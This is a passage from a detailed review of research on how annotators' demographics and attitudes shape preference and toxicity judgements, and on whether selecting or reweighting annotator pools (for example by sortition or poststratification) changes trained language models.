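The estimates stayed almost the same. The difference between Black and Asian annotators was 0.18 points before the change and 0.19 after it, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The original analysis had treated 13,036 ratings almost as if they came from 13,036 people, when they came from 262 people who rated about 50 comments each. A sample of 262 people that matches the United States on race contains only a few dozen Black annotators, and a few unusually strict ones could produce the whole difference.

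The reanalysis shows only that this dataset is insufficient to determine whether the groups judge alike. To find out whether a characteristic predicts judgements, a developer needs many annotators, and extra judgements from the same annotators are a poor substitute.

Maurer and colleagues then examined four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful text with a cautious method that pushes weak effects towards zero. In POPQUORN and a dataset of hate speech, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own, but some had an effect in combination. In the hate-speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. If the ratings were averaged over everyone, age would seem not to matter. Weighting a pool to match the population on age and ideology separately could still leave older conservatives over-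 or under-represented.

### Do attitudes predict more?

Annotators' attitudes (what they believe or value) often predict their judgements better than their demographics do. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, an early and influential comparison, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people without using slurs or swear words. The annotators also answered questions about their beliefs, including those on a standard psychological scale of racist beliefs.

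The table shows how each characteristic was related to an annotator's average offensiveness rating for the five anti-Black posts. For beliefs and politics, the last column is the square of the published correlation. For gender and race, it is the published difference between groups, converted to the same scale.

| Characteristic | Who rated the posts as more offensive | Share of variation explained |
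|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | People with lower scores | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | People with higher scores | 20% |
| Political leaning | Liberals | 14% |
| Gender | Women | 2.5% |
| Race | Black annotators | 1% |

These percentages aren't comparable with the 6.2% that Wang and colleagues found, because averaging each person's ratings over five similar posts removes some of the residual and makes every characteristic appear to explain more. Race was also unlikely to explain much, since 85% of the annotators were white. The ranking within the table is still striking, and a pool with the right racial mix could clearly have the wrong mix of beliefs about race.

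This finding may be partly circular, though. The scale of racist beliefs includes denying that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with a statement are unlikely to call it offensive, so the scale partly measures the same opinion as the rating. In a second study by Sap and colleagues, 173 annotators rated 571 posts and answered only one question from each scale. Annotators with more racist beliefs still tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the link was weaker.

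Later studies have tested attitudes against demographics more directly. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, asked annotators in Britain whether online posts were sexist or misogynistic. Annotators who scored high on authoritarianism were more likely to say yes than those with moderate scores. Annotators who strongly favoured social hierarchy or were hostile to feminist demands were less likely to say yes. The difference between men and women was not significant after a correction for testing several characteristics at once.

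This study had only 43 annotators, so it shares POPQUORN's weakness to a greater degree. The estimated gender difference was large, with men having about three times the odds of calling a post sexist, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Annotators with very high authoritarianism scores did not differ significantly from the moderate group either, which is odd if authoritarianism drives the judgements. Authoritarianism and support for hierarchy are both common on the political right, yet they shifted judgements in opposite directions. If this pattern is real, recruiters who ask only a single question about left and right might detect neither effect.

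D3CODE gives firmer evidence because it has thousands of annotators. Maurer and colleagues divided them at random into two halves and analysed each half separately. The only characteristic with a clear effect of its own in both halves was "care", a score for how much a person values protecting vulnerable people from harm. Age, gender and country mattered in some combinations, but not consistently on their own.

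In the fourth dataset, from which Orlikowski and colleagues drew their sample in 2023, the best predictors of toxicity ratings were whether the annotator was happy to see the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These questions are even closer to the judgement itself, and the answers predict it well because the questions are nearly the same. They can't be used as stratification variables, since nobody can recruit people to a quota based on their reaction to a comment they haven't seen.

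*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) takes this approach further. A language model reads some of an annotator's past ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. These profiles held more usable information about the annotator's other ratings than demographics did, and grouping people by their values explained more of the variation in ratings than grouping them by the most predictive demographic characteristics. The comparison somewhat favours the value profiles because they come from the annotator's own ratings, much like the identification numbers in the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues. A pool also can't be weighted to match the value profiles of a population, because no census records them.

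Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, predicted Reddit users' verdicts on whether someone had behaved badly in a personal conflict. They compared predictions based on what users had revealed elsewhere about their demographics, experiences, attitudes or relationships. An unfiltered sample of a user's comments worked better than comments selected for any one of these types, including attitudes.

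### Choosing between chatbots

People can prefer one chatbot answer to another without finding either offensive. The most relevant large study of such preferences is HUMAINE, the project in which Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 annotators compare 28 chatbots. They measured how far a chatbot's rank within each group differed from its overall rank:

| Characteristic | Average shift in rank, out of 28 places |
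|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 |
| Politics | 1.5 |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 |

One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second with the younger group and tenth with the older. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the overall ranking, did better with older annotators. Older people also declared ties slightly more often, in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for the youngest group.

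It is hard to judge from a change in rank how much opinions differ. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots had scores too close to tell apart, so a small change in preferences could move one of them several places. Age mattered most among the three characteristics, but the study did not examine gender, education, income or any attitude other than political affiliation.

Politics probably had a small effect because annotators chose their own topics, most often health, sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts. Republicans and Democrats have little reason to disagree about cooking, for example. Annotators who compared answers about abortion or immigration might well divide by politics more than by age, but we can't tell from this study. The study also provides little evidence about views on safety. When the researchers asked which chatbot was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the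 answers were ties, perhaps because ordinary conversations seldom raise such issues.

Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, ran the study and employs all three authors. It has a commercial interest in showing that the make-up of an annotator pool matters. It has also released the data, so others can check the result.

### The same characteristic, a different task

HUMAINE found a clear role for age, while studies of offensive text suggest that attitudes matter more. Both findings can be right because the importance of a characteristic depends on what annotators are judging. In a single project, Pei and Jurgens found that education had no significant effect on offensiveness ratings, but that annotators with graduate degrees scored higher than those with only a high school education when answering questions about a passage of text. A developer who checked only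 the offensiveness ratings would have concluded that there was no need to stratify by education.

An effect can also reverse direction even when the question stays the same. Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators were less likely than liberal ones to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, although those posts contained no prejudice. Conservatives also objected more to swearing. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to label social-media posts about US elections as hate speech. The correlation was about 0.14, so political leaning accounted for about 2% of the variation in labels.

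A pool with too many conservatives could therefore teach a model to tolerate one kind of post and penalise another, even if conservatives and liberals call posts toxic equally often overall. Maurer and colleagues found only one effect that appeared in both POPQUORN and the hate-speech data, and it concerned the number of negative words in a text, not the characteristics of the annotators.

The best characteristic to stratify by therefore depends on the project. For general conversation with a chatbot, the best evidence favours age. For judgements of offensive language, attitudes towards the group or behaviour in question look more important than the annotator's demographics. Preference datasets often mix both kinds of request with many others that nobody has studied in this way. A variable may also determine the outcome of contested comparisons even if it makes no difference to most of the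 dataset.

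## Does a model trained on one group's judgements behave differently?

Differences between annotators matter to a developer only if they carry over into the trained model. The most direct test is to train a separate copy of the same language model on each group's judgements and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for gender, politics and ethnicity in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*.

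The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each annotator read five answers to requests about gender and rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, stereotyped, or helpful. This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality and 27,375 in all.

The requests came from collections that researchers use to test chatbots for bias and harm, so some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". To get a wide range of answers, Ali and colleagues used a small model without safety filtering and sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. All annotators judged answers from the same set of 1,761, with about three annotators per answer, so the groups couldn't choose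 different topics as they could in HUMAINE.

### How the groups rated the answers

The published differences in ratings are odds ratios. The odds of agreeing are the share of a group who agree divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a more familiar form, assuming that 40% of the second group agrees.

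| Quality | Groups compared | Odds ratio | Share of first group agreeing, if 40% of the second does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men and women | 0.82 | 35% |
| Stereotyped | Men and women | 0.79 | 35% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives and liberals | 1.27 | 46% |
| Emotionally aware | Black and White annotators | 1.44 | 49% |
| Sensitive | Conservatives and liberals | 1.28 | 46% |
| Sensitive | Black and White annotators | 1.58 | 51% |
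| Helpful | Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | 0.59 | 28% |

Ali and colleagues describe these ratios as percentages, saying for example that men rated the answers 18% less toxic. This wording is easy to misread, because the odds were 18% lower, not the ratings.

They also report 27.9% for two different qualities. In the abstract, they say that conservatives rated the answers 27.9% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. In the results, they give 27.9% for sensitivity and 27% for emotional awareness. Their full regression tables match the results, with odds ratios of 1.279 for sensitivity and 1.271 for emotional awareness. The error makes no substantive difference because the two figures are almost the same.

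Politics made no detectable difference to ratings of toxicity, and gender made none to ratings of emotional awareness. The best stratification variable therefore depends on which quality the developer cares about, even for this one set of answers.

### How the trained models differed

For each comparison, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and used DPO to train a separate model on each set. They did this with seven freely available models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all "uncensored" versions that refuse fewer requests. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

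| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Quality scored | First group's score minus second's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female and male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

The difference of 0.049 between the liberal and conservative models means that about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised the score by 0.083, so the difference is more than half of the total effect. The gender gap is relatively smaller, at about a seventh of the 0.242 drop in toxicity from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

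### A puzzle in the signs

Conservative and Black annotators rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower.

But DPO learns from pairs of answers, not from the level of the ratings, and Ali and colleagues define the preferred answer as the one with the higher rating. If a liberal gives two answers a 2 and a 4, and a conservative gives them a 3 and a 5, both produce the same training pair. Rating every answer higher by the same amount should not affect the model, so something else must have differed between the groups.

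Generosity may still have mattered because of how the researchers formed the pairs. They call each rating an "accept/reject judgment", which suggests a cut-off. Suppose that any answer rated "agree" counted as accepted. If liberals accept 40 answers out of 100, and conservatives accept the same 40 plus six borderline ones, the conservative model learns from a weaker set of accepted answers. This would fit all three results, because the models trained on the more critical group's ratings scored better in each comparison. For example, women called more answers toxic than men did, and the models trained on women's ratings were less toxic.

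Another possibility is that some groups' ratings gave a clearer signal. According to *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO learns more from requests whose possible answers differ strongly in appeal. A group that rates nearly everything highly, or whose members contradict one another, would teach the model less. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

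| Groups | Agreement on toxicity within each group |
|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | 0.39 and 0.33 |
| White and Black | 0.35 and 0.44 |
| Female and male | 0.38 and 0.38 |

Only the political comparison fits the noise explanation. Black annotators agreed with one another more than White annotators did. Women agreed with one another as much as men did, but models trained on the two groups' judgements still differed. These figures are for toxicity, so they are indirect evidence about emotional awareness, but they count against noise as a general explanation.

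The groups may also have meant different things by emotional awareness, which is closest to Ali and colleagues' view. Conservatives may have found warmth that liberals didn't in answers written from a Republican perspective. A model trained on conservatives' ratings could then be more emotionally aware by conservatives' standards but less so by those of GPT-4o-mini, the AI judge. The difference of 0.049 would then partly reflect which group's standards were closer to the judge's. Two human experts agreed with the judge 85% of the time on 50 answers, but two experts can't represent all the groups in the comparison.

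Finally, the gaps could be due to the particular sample. Only 138 annotators were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, spread over 1,761 answers. The White subset was the same size, so the two sets of models probably learned mostly from different answers. The results were consistent across the seven models, but that does not rule out an unusual group of annotators if all seven learned from the same people. The p-values have the same weakness because they reflect variation within and between models, not between samples of annotators. The Black and White subsets could also differ in country, age or politics, even with equal numbers of ratings.

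Researchers could test some of these explanations with the existing ratings. They could test the effect of generosity by setting the cut-off so that every group accepts the same share of answers, and then retraining. They could test for chance by splitting the White annotators at random and training a model on each half. If the two models differed by 0.05, the gap between Black and White annotators would be weak evidence of an effect of ethnicity.

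The existing data cannot show whether the AI judge favours one group's standards. Testing this would require new annotators from both groups to rate the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether conservatives' ratings produce a less emotionally aware model or just one that GPT-4o-mini rates lower.

### Disagreement within groups

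Agreement of 0.33 to 0.44 is low. Annotators gave differing ratings to about 85% of the answers, and much of that disagreement was between people of the same gender, ethnicity or politics. Ali and colleagues tested five ways of handling it, using everyone's toxicity ratings:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
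| Majority vote on each answer | −0.158 |
| One rating of each answer, picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between the female and male models. Some of the differences in the table probably come from the amount of data, since everyone agreed on only about 260 of the 1,761 answers. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves only one rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping them all. With three annotators and five options, there is often no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which loses information that an average keeps.

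The rating scale and the training method also affected how much toxicity fell. It fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, but by 0.198 when the researchers reduced the scale to a yes-or-no judgement. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, lowered it by only 0.020.

These comparisons show how much toxicity fell. They don't show whose views the model reflects, because a developer could lower toxicity a great deal with an unrepresentative annotator pool. The comparisons do suggest that a careful choice of stratification variables can be wasted if a later step discards most of the annotators' judgements.

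### Who gets to choose the model

Developers also use annotators' judgements to choose between finished models, and a skewed pool can distort that choice even if no model is trained on the judgements. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) with 1,500 annotators born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Prolific approximately matched the American and British samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender.

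The annotators wrote their own messages. In some conversations they could raise any topic, while in others the researchers asked them to choose one that reflected their values or that people around them disagreed about. Up to four models replied to the first message, and the annotator rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

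For the sampling test, Kirk and colleagues drew a panel at random from the American annotators and picked the model that panel scored highest on average. They then checked how the whole American sample, and groups within it, had scored that model. They repeated this many times with panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the whole sample, and with panels of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

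Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Panels of 100 men also made choices that suited the population less well than those of panels of 100 people drawn from everyone. Compared with the mixed panels, all-White panels made choices that suited the population as a whole at least as well, but suited non-White people less well.

Suppose, for example, that a country is 75% White. White people give model A an average score of 80 and model B 76, while everyone else gives A 60 and B 70. The national averages are 75 for A and 74.5 for B. An all-White panel will usually pick A. A mixed panel finds the two almost tied and picks B nearly half the time. Compared with the all-White panel, the mixed panel lowers the national score by about a quarter of a point on average, but raises the score among non-White people by nearly five points. A developer who looked only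 at the national average would conclude that the all-White panel was better.

In the American sample, even the most popular model was the annotator's first choice only about 45% of the time it appeared, against up to three rivals, so a perfectly representative panel would still have left many people with a model they wouldn't have picked.

Kirk and colleagues note that their samples are too small to be representative on characteristics they didn't measure. They also can't fully separate annotators' preferences from the topics annotators discuss. Older annotators, for example, brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones, so an older panel might favour a model because it gives good travel advice. The test doesn't show how training on a skewed panel's judgements would change a model, although Sana and colleagues later used PRISM's judgements to train models, giving annotators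 different weights.

### When the answers are too similar

Annotators can teach a model their values only if the answers they compare differ in values. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing PRISM's annotators with an AI judge that always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as the more traditional answer over the more secular one. This is like having the most skewed annotator pool possible, in which everyone prefers the same value.

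They trained two versions of Meta's Llama, using DPO and three other fine-tuning methods. In one dataset, the candidate answers were PRISM's originals, which came from 21 models. In another, a single Llama model had generated them in the usual way, one at a time. With either dataset, the fine-tuned models learned almost nothing about the chosen value, even from a completely one-sided pool. They expressed it more strongly than the original model only about half the time, which is close to chance.

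For a third dataset, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The trained models then beat the original about 70 to 90% of the time. The instruction also changed which answers the judge could choose from. In their separate test with everyday requests, it raised the share of answer sets containing a traditional reply from 15% to 60%.

The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately so that the judge's errors would affect all three datasets alike, but the win rates therefore don't show whether human annotators would notice the change.

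In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by tracking models' stances on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. Training on two popular preference datasets barely changed the stances. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took much the same position and differed in length, tone or style. The researchers then created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were the chosen ones, DPO raised one Llama model's average probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in much early RLHF, left it unchanged, probably because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

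Most of the models' stances came from an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. One Llama model became much more neutral on immigration after training on real chatbot conversations, and more supportive after training on machine-written answers. The source of the example answers may therefore matter more for a model's values than the make-up of the annotator pool.

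This may help to explain why Ali and colleagues found any differences between groups. The answers they had annotators judge came from a model that sometimes wrote as a believer in patriarchy and sometimes as an advocate of equality, so the annotators had clear contrasts to judge. Models trained on each group's judgements might have been nearly identical if the same annotators had judged four polite replies from one commercial chatbot.

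The Community Alignment dataset would allow a better version of the experiment. Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the answers that annotators compared, and at least ten annotators judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Researchers could train one model on younger annotators' choices and another on older annotators' choices, with both groups judging many of the same answers.

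### Do the effects spread to other values?

If annotators' views on toxicity affect only a model's toxicity, a developer can choose stratification variables separately for each kind of judgement. If those views also affect the model's other behaviour, a skew in the annotator pool that seems harmless for one kind of request could change the model's answers to another.

Ali and colleagues found no significant spread. The models trained on women's and men's ratings differed in toxicity but not in emotional awareness. The models trained on different political or ethnic groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ in toxicity.

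In the same study, training on either toxicity or emotional awareness improved the other, even though the differences between groups didn't carry over. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on emotional awareness itself. Training on emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.146.

For gender, the effect may have been too small for the study to detect. If emotional awareness rises by 0.068 when toxicity falls by 0.242, a toxicity gap of 0.035 would produce a gap of only about 0.01 in emotional awareness. By the same ratio, politics and ethnicity would produce toxicity gaps of about 0.08, which should have been easier to detect. Perhaps training on either quality makes an uncensored model more polite, whoever supplied the ratings, while the groups' tastes affect only the quality they rated.

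Training a model on one narrow subject can change its answers on unrelated ones. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics, written in dry academic prose with either a right-leaning or a left-leaning slant. They then asked it about subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and had an AI judge place the answers on a political scale from 0 to 1. Right-leaning economics moved the model 0.186 to the right on average, and left-leaning economics moved it 0.168 to the left. Just 50 answers about workplace policy, written like a human-resources consultant's advice on discrimination and inclusion, moved it 0.152 to the left.

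The size of the effect varied with the model and the training data. Google's smaller Gemma 3 model moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When an equal amount of ordinary assistant data was mixed in, the leftward shift roughly halved, and the rightward shift remained significant on only two of ten subjects. Preference datasets usually mix many kinds of request, so a skew in one part might spread less than these experiments suggest.

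A shift in political answers also doesn't prove that a model has picked up an ideology. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Both models became more supportive of gun rights and abortion, although Terry had expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. They may just have learned to state opinions, or become less coherent. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its support for gun rights could have looked like a conservative shift. Graham and colleagues' result is more convincing because their two economics datasets moved the model in opposite directions.

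Both of these studies used supervised fine-tuning on written answers, not preferences. Training a model to imitate a text makes all of the text's features more likely in its output, including a slant that nobody intended to teach. Preference training depends on how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one, so a slant that both answers share should largely cancel out. A slant would not cancel out if conservative annotators consistently chose the more conservative of two answers about economics. It is unknown whether the model would then also move to the right on criminal justice.

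*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) comes closer to the right design. It used DPO to train separate models on 49 values, with 4,000 preference pairs for each, to study how such training generalises. But it sorted the pairs by the values in the answers, not by who chose those answers. A study of annotator groups would need to test a similarly wide range of values. Ali and colleagues measured only two qualities. A model trained on one group's view of toxicity could change its answers about immigration or religion without changing its score on either quality.

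## Does selecting or reweighting annotators bring a model closer to the population?

Ali and colleagues found that models trained on different groups' judgements can behave differently. A developer who wants to represent a whole country also needs to know whether correcting the mix of annotators brings a model closer to what its people would choose. Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators, and Sana, Wu and Wells with real ones. Both teams report improvements, but their results give little guidance on which stratification variables to use.

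### Correcting a pool by copying

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues correct an annotator pool by duplicating some of its judgements. They calculate ordinary poststratification weights, multiply them all by a constant, and round each result to a whole number. Each annotator's judgements then appear in the training data that many times.

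Half of their simulated population is type A, who are less likely to call a tweet offensive, and half is type B, who are more likely to. In the skewed pool, two thirds of the annotators are type A, so the weights are 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75 for type A and 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5 for type B. Only the ratio matters, so the researchers multiply both weights by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. Each type A judgement then appears once and each type B judgement twice.

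Rounding works perfectly here, but it can undo most of a correction when the weights aren't close to whole numbers. In the earlier pool of 100 annotators, the weights for the four combinations of age and religion were 2, 0.75, 1.4 and 0.6. Rounding them gives 2, 1, 1 and 1, which raises support for the religious reply from 41% to only 44.5%, compared with 53% nationally. Multiplying the weights by five before rounding brings support to 52.4%, but makes the dataset five times as large. A developer can avoid this trade-off by using the exact weights in the loss, an alternative that Eckman, Ma and colleagues mention.

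### What the simulation found

The simulation started from 3,000 real tweets. For each tweet, the researchers calculated the share of 12 real judgements that were "offensive". They subtracted a fixed amount, β, from that share to get the probability that a type A annotator would call the tweet offensive, and added β to get the probability for type B. For example, if half of the real judgements were "offensive" and β is 0.2, a type A annotator has a 30% chance of calling the tweet offensive and a type B annotator has a 70% chance. The researchers tried values of β from 0.05 to 0.3 and built four datasets for each value.

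| Dataset | Simulated judgements per tweet | Expected change in the average at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 from type A, 6 from type B | None |
| Skewed | 6 from type A, 3 from type B | 10 points too low |
| More skewed | 9 from type A, 3 from type B | 15 points too low |
| Corrected | 6 from type A, 3 from type B used twice | None |

The last column is simple arithmetic and ignores the fact that no probability can go below 0 or above 1.

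The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on each dataset and measured its calibration, or how closely its average predicted probability matched the average share of annotators who found the tweets offensive. Training on the skewed datasets produced a calibration error that grew with β, while training on the corrected dataset kept the error about as small as training on the representative one.

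This is good evidence that the correction carries over to the trained model, at least when training lasts only five passes over the data, as it did for RoBERTa here. Byrd and Lipton found that weights lost their effect in much longer training.

The simulation is much weaker evidence that reweighting works on real pools, because it adjusts on exactly the variable that causes the skew. Its annotators differ only by type, and the researchers know everyone's type. A developer usually has only a stand-in, such as age, for whatever drives the judgements.

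Suppose 80% of type B people are older and 80% of type A people are younger. The developer knows only people's ages, so they weight the skewed pool to match the population on age. Type B annotators' share of the total weight rises from 33% to 39%, but it should be 50%. Weighting on a trait that predicts type correctly 80% of the time therefore removes only about a third of the skew.

### Why accuracy hardly changed

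The choice of dataset had little effect on F1, a common measure of accuracy that combines how many of the offensive tweets a model catches with how often the tweets it flags are offensive. F1 depends only on the model's yes-or-no labels. If a skewed pool lowers a tweet's estimated offensiveness from 80% to 70%, the model still labels it offensive. The label changes only when the estimate crosses the cut-off, so a skew affects F1 mainly through tweets on which people are closely divided.

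A developer who checks only a model's accuracy could therefore miss a skewed annotator pool. But the calibration measure misses errors that cancel out, because it compares two averages over all the tweets. A model that is 10 points too high on half of them and 10 points too low on the other half gets a perfect score.

An earlier version of the paper described the measure as the average error on individual tweets. After a reader, Narjes Tahaei, noticed that the calculation didn't match this description, Eckman, Ma and colleagues corrected the name and formula and added results for the average error on individual tweets. That error grew with β, in a pattern that resembled the one for F1 rather than the original calibration result. So the simulation shows that copying can correct a model's overall tendency to call tweets offensive, but not that it brings the model closer to the population on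 each tweet, which matters more for a chatbot that answers one request at a time.

### The failure on hate speech

The researchers repeated the simulation with judgements of whether tweets were hate speech, only 16.7% of which were positive. Here the correction didn't improve calibration or F1. For β between 0.1 and 0.2, even the model trained on representative data had a larger calibration error than the other models.

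Eckman, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and to the design of the simulation. The design alone could produce the strange ranking. If none of the original annotators called a tweet hateful and β is 0.3, the rate for type A annotators stays at 0%, because it can't go lower, while the rate for type B annotators rises to 30%. A representative pool then averages 15% and the skewed pool 10%. But the calibration error formula compares the model with the original 0%, so the skewed pool looks more accurate. Because so many tweets are near zero, this could easily hide any benefit from the correction.

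The results for closely divided tweets fit this explanation. Among tweets that 40 to 60% of the original annotators had called hateful, the probabilities never reached 0 or 1, and the corrected model performed much like the representative one. Both seemed better than the models trained on skewed data. The failure on hate speech is therefore not strong evidence against reweighting, but corrections are still likely to be unreliable when one answer is very rare.

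### Choosing annotators by lottery

Sana and colleagues tried to make a model represent adults in the United States, using real preference judgements from 1,394 annotators in PRISM, an international dataset of chatbot conversations.

They borrowed their method from citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who deliberate on public questions. Organisers choose the members by sortition, or random selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and some volunteer. Volunteers are rarely typical of the population, so the organisers set quotas and use an algorithm to draw a panel that meets them.

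Usually a vast number of panels would meet the quotas. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, finds a selection of these panels, gives each a probability, and draws one. It sets the probabilities to make the lowest chance of any volunteer serving as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. In data from ten real assemblies, an older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of serving in nine. Under LEXIMIN, the least likely volunteer had 26 to 65% of the chance that everyone would have had without quotas.

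Suppose the lottery must choose two younger and two older people from a pool of eight younger and two older volunteers. Both older volunteers are certain to serve, and each younger one has a 25% chance. If a developer uses these chances as weights, each older person counts four times as much as each younger one. Poststratification would give the same ratio.

When the lottery has several quotas, it requires only the population's shares on each variable separately, as raking does. A panel can therefore have the right number of women and the right number of young people but the wrong number of young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out.

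### One panel or everyone

Sana and colleagues set quotas on seven characteristics: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment status, gender and age. They took population figures for religion from Pew Research Center and the rest from the US Census Bureau. Each group's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its population share, so a group that makes up half of the country could fill between 45 and 55% of the panel. Answers such as "Other" had no quota. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members, about a tenth of the pool.

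The researchers then used DPO to train versions of Meta's Llama in four ways:

- The panel model learned only from the 145 annotators on one panel drawn by the lottery.
- The weighted model learned from all 1,394 annotators, each weighted by their chance of being drawn.
- The full-pool model learned from everyone's comparisons without weights.
- The US-subset model learned from the 230 annotators whom PRISM's creators had marked as a representative American sample.

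The study used as its standard 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on for an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions about each principle. The trained models and the original Llama each answered all 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers in shuffled order.

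These results are for the largest version, which has 8 billion parameters. The last column shows how many of the other four models each model outperformed on average.

| Model | Annotators | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison in training | Rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
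| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Original Llama | None | None | None | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8% of the time and the US-subset model 57.6% of the time. The weighted model beat the full-pool model only 52.0% of the time.

All three sizes of model finished in the same order. Sana and colleagues also report that the advantage of sortition grows with model size, which is true of two comparisons but not of a third:

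| Lead, in rivals beaten | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted model over full pool | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| Panel over US subset | 0.157 | 0.242 | 0.341 |
| Panel over full pool | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.529 |

The panel's lead over the full pool was largest for the middle-sized model, and the largest model came from a different release of Llama, so the trend is weak evidence that representation matters more in bigger models.

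### Was the panel really American?

Only 56 of the 145 panel members belonged to PRISM's US study group, while 27 were in the British group and 62 were elsewhere. Sana and colleagues drew the panel from annotators in every country because the larger pool made the quotas easier to meet, which they acknowledge was a compromise.

This study of representation therefore omits country. The panel roughly matches the United States on religion and education, but 61% of its members are from outside the US group. If Americans and the others differ by ten points on a request, the panel is wrong by about six points under the two-group shortcut, however well it meets its seven quotas.

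This makes the panel's win over the US subset hard to interpret. The panel may have won because quotas on characteristics such as religion and education made it represent Americans better than the US subset did, even though most of its members were not American. The panel model may also have won for reasons unrelated to whom the panel represented.

### Does the yardstick measure representation?

The project behind the 75 principles recruited a broadly representative group of the public by age, gender, income and geography. Of these, only age and gender are among the panel's seven quotas. The people who wrote the principles may therefore not have matched the country on religion or education, and the panel may not have matched it on income. Even if a better match on religion changed the model, comparing the model with these principles might not show an improvement.

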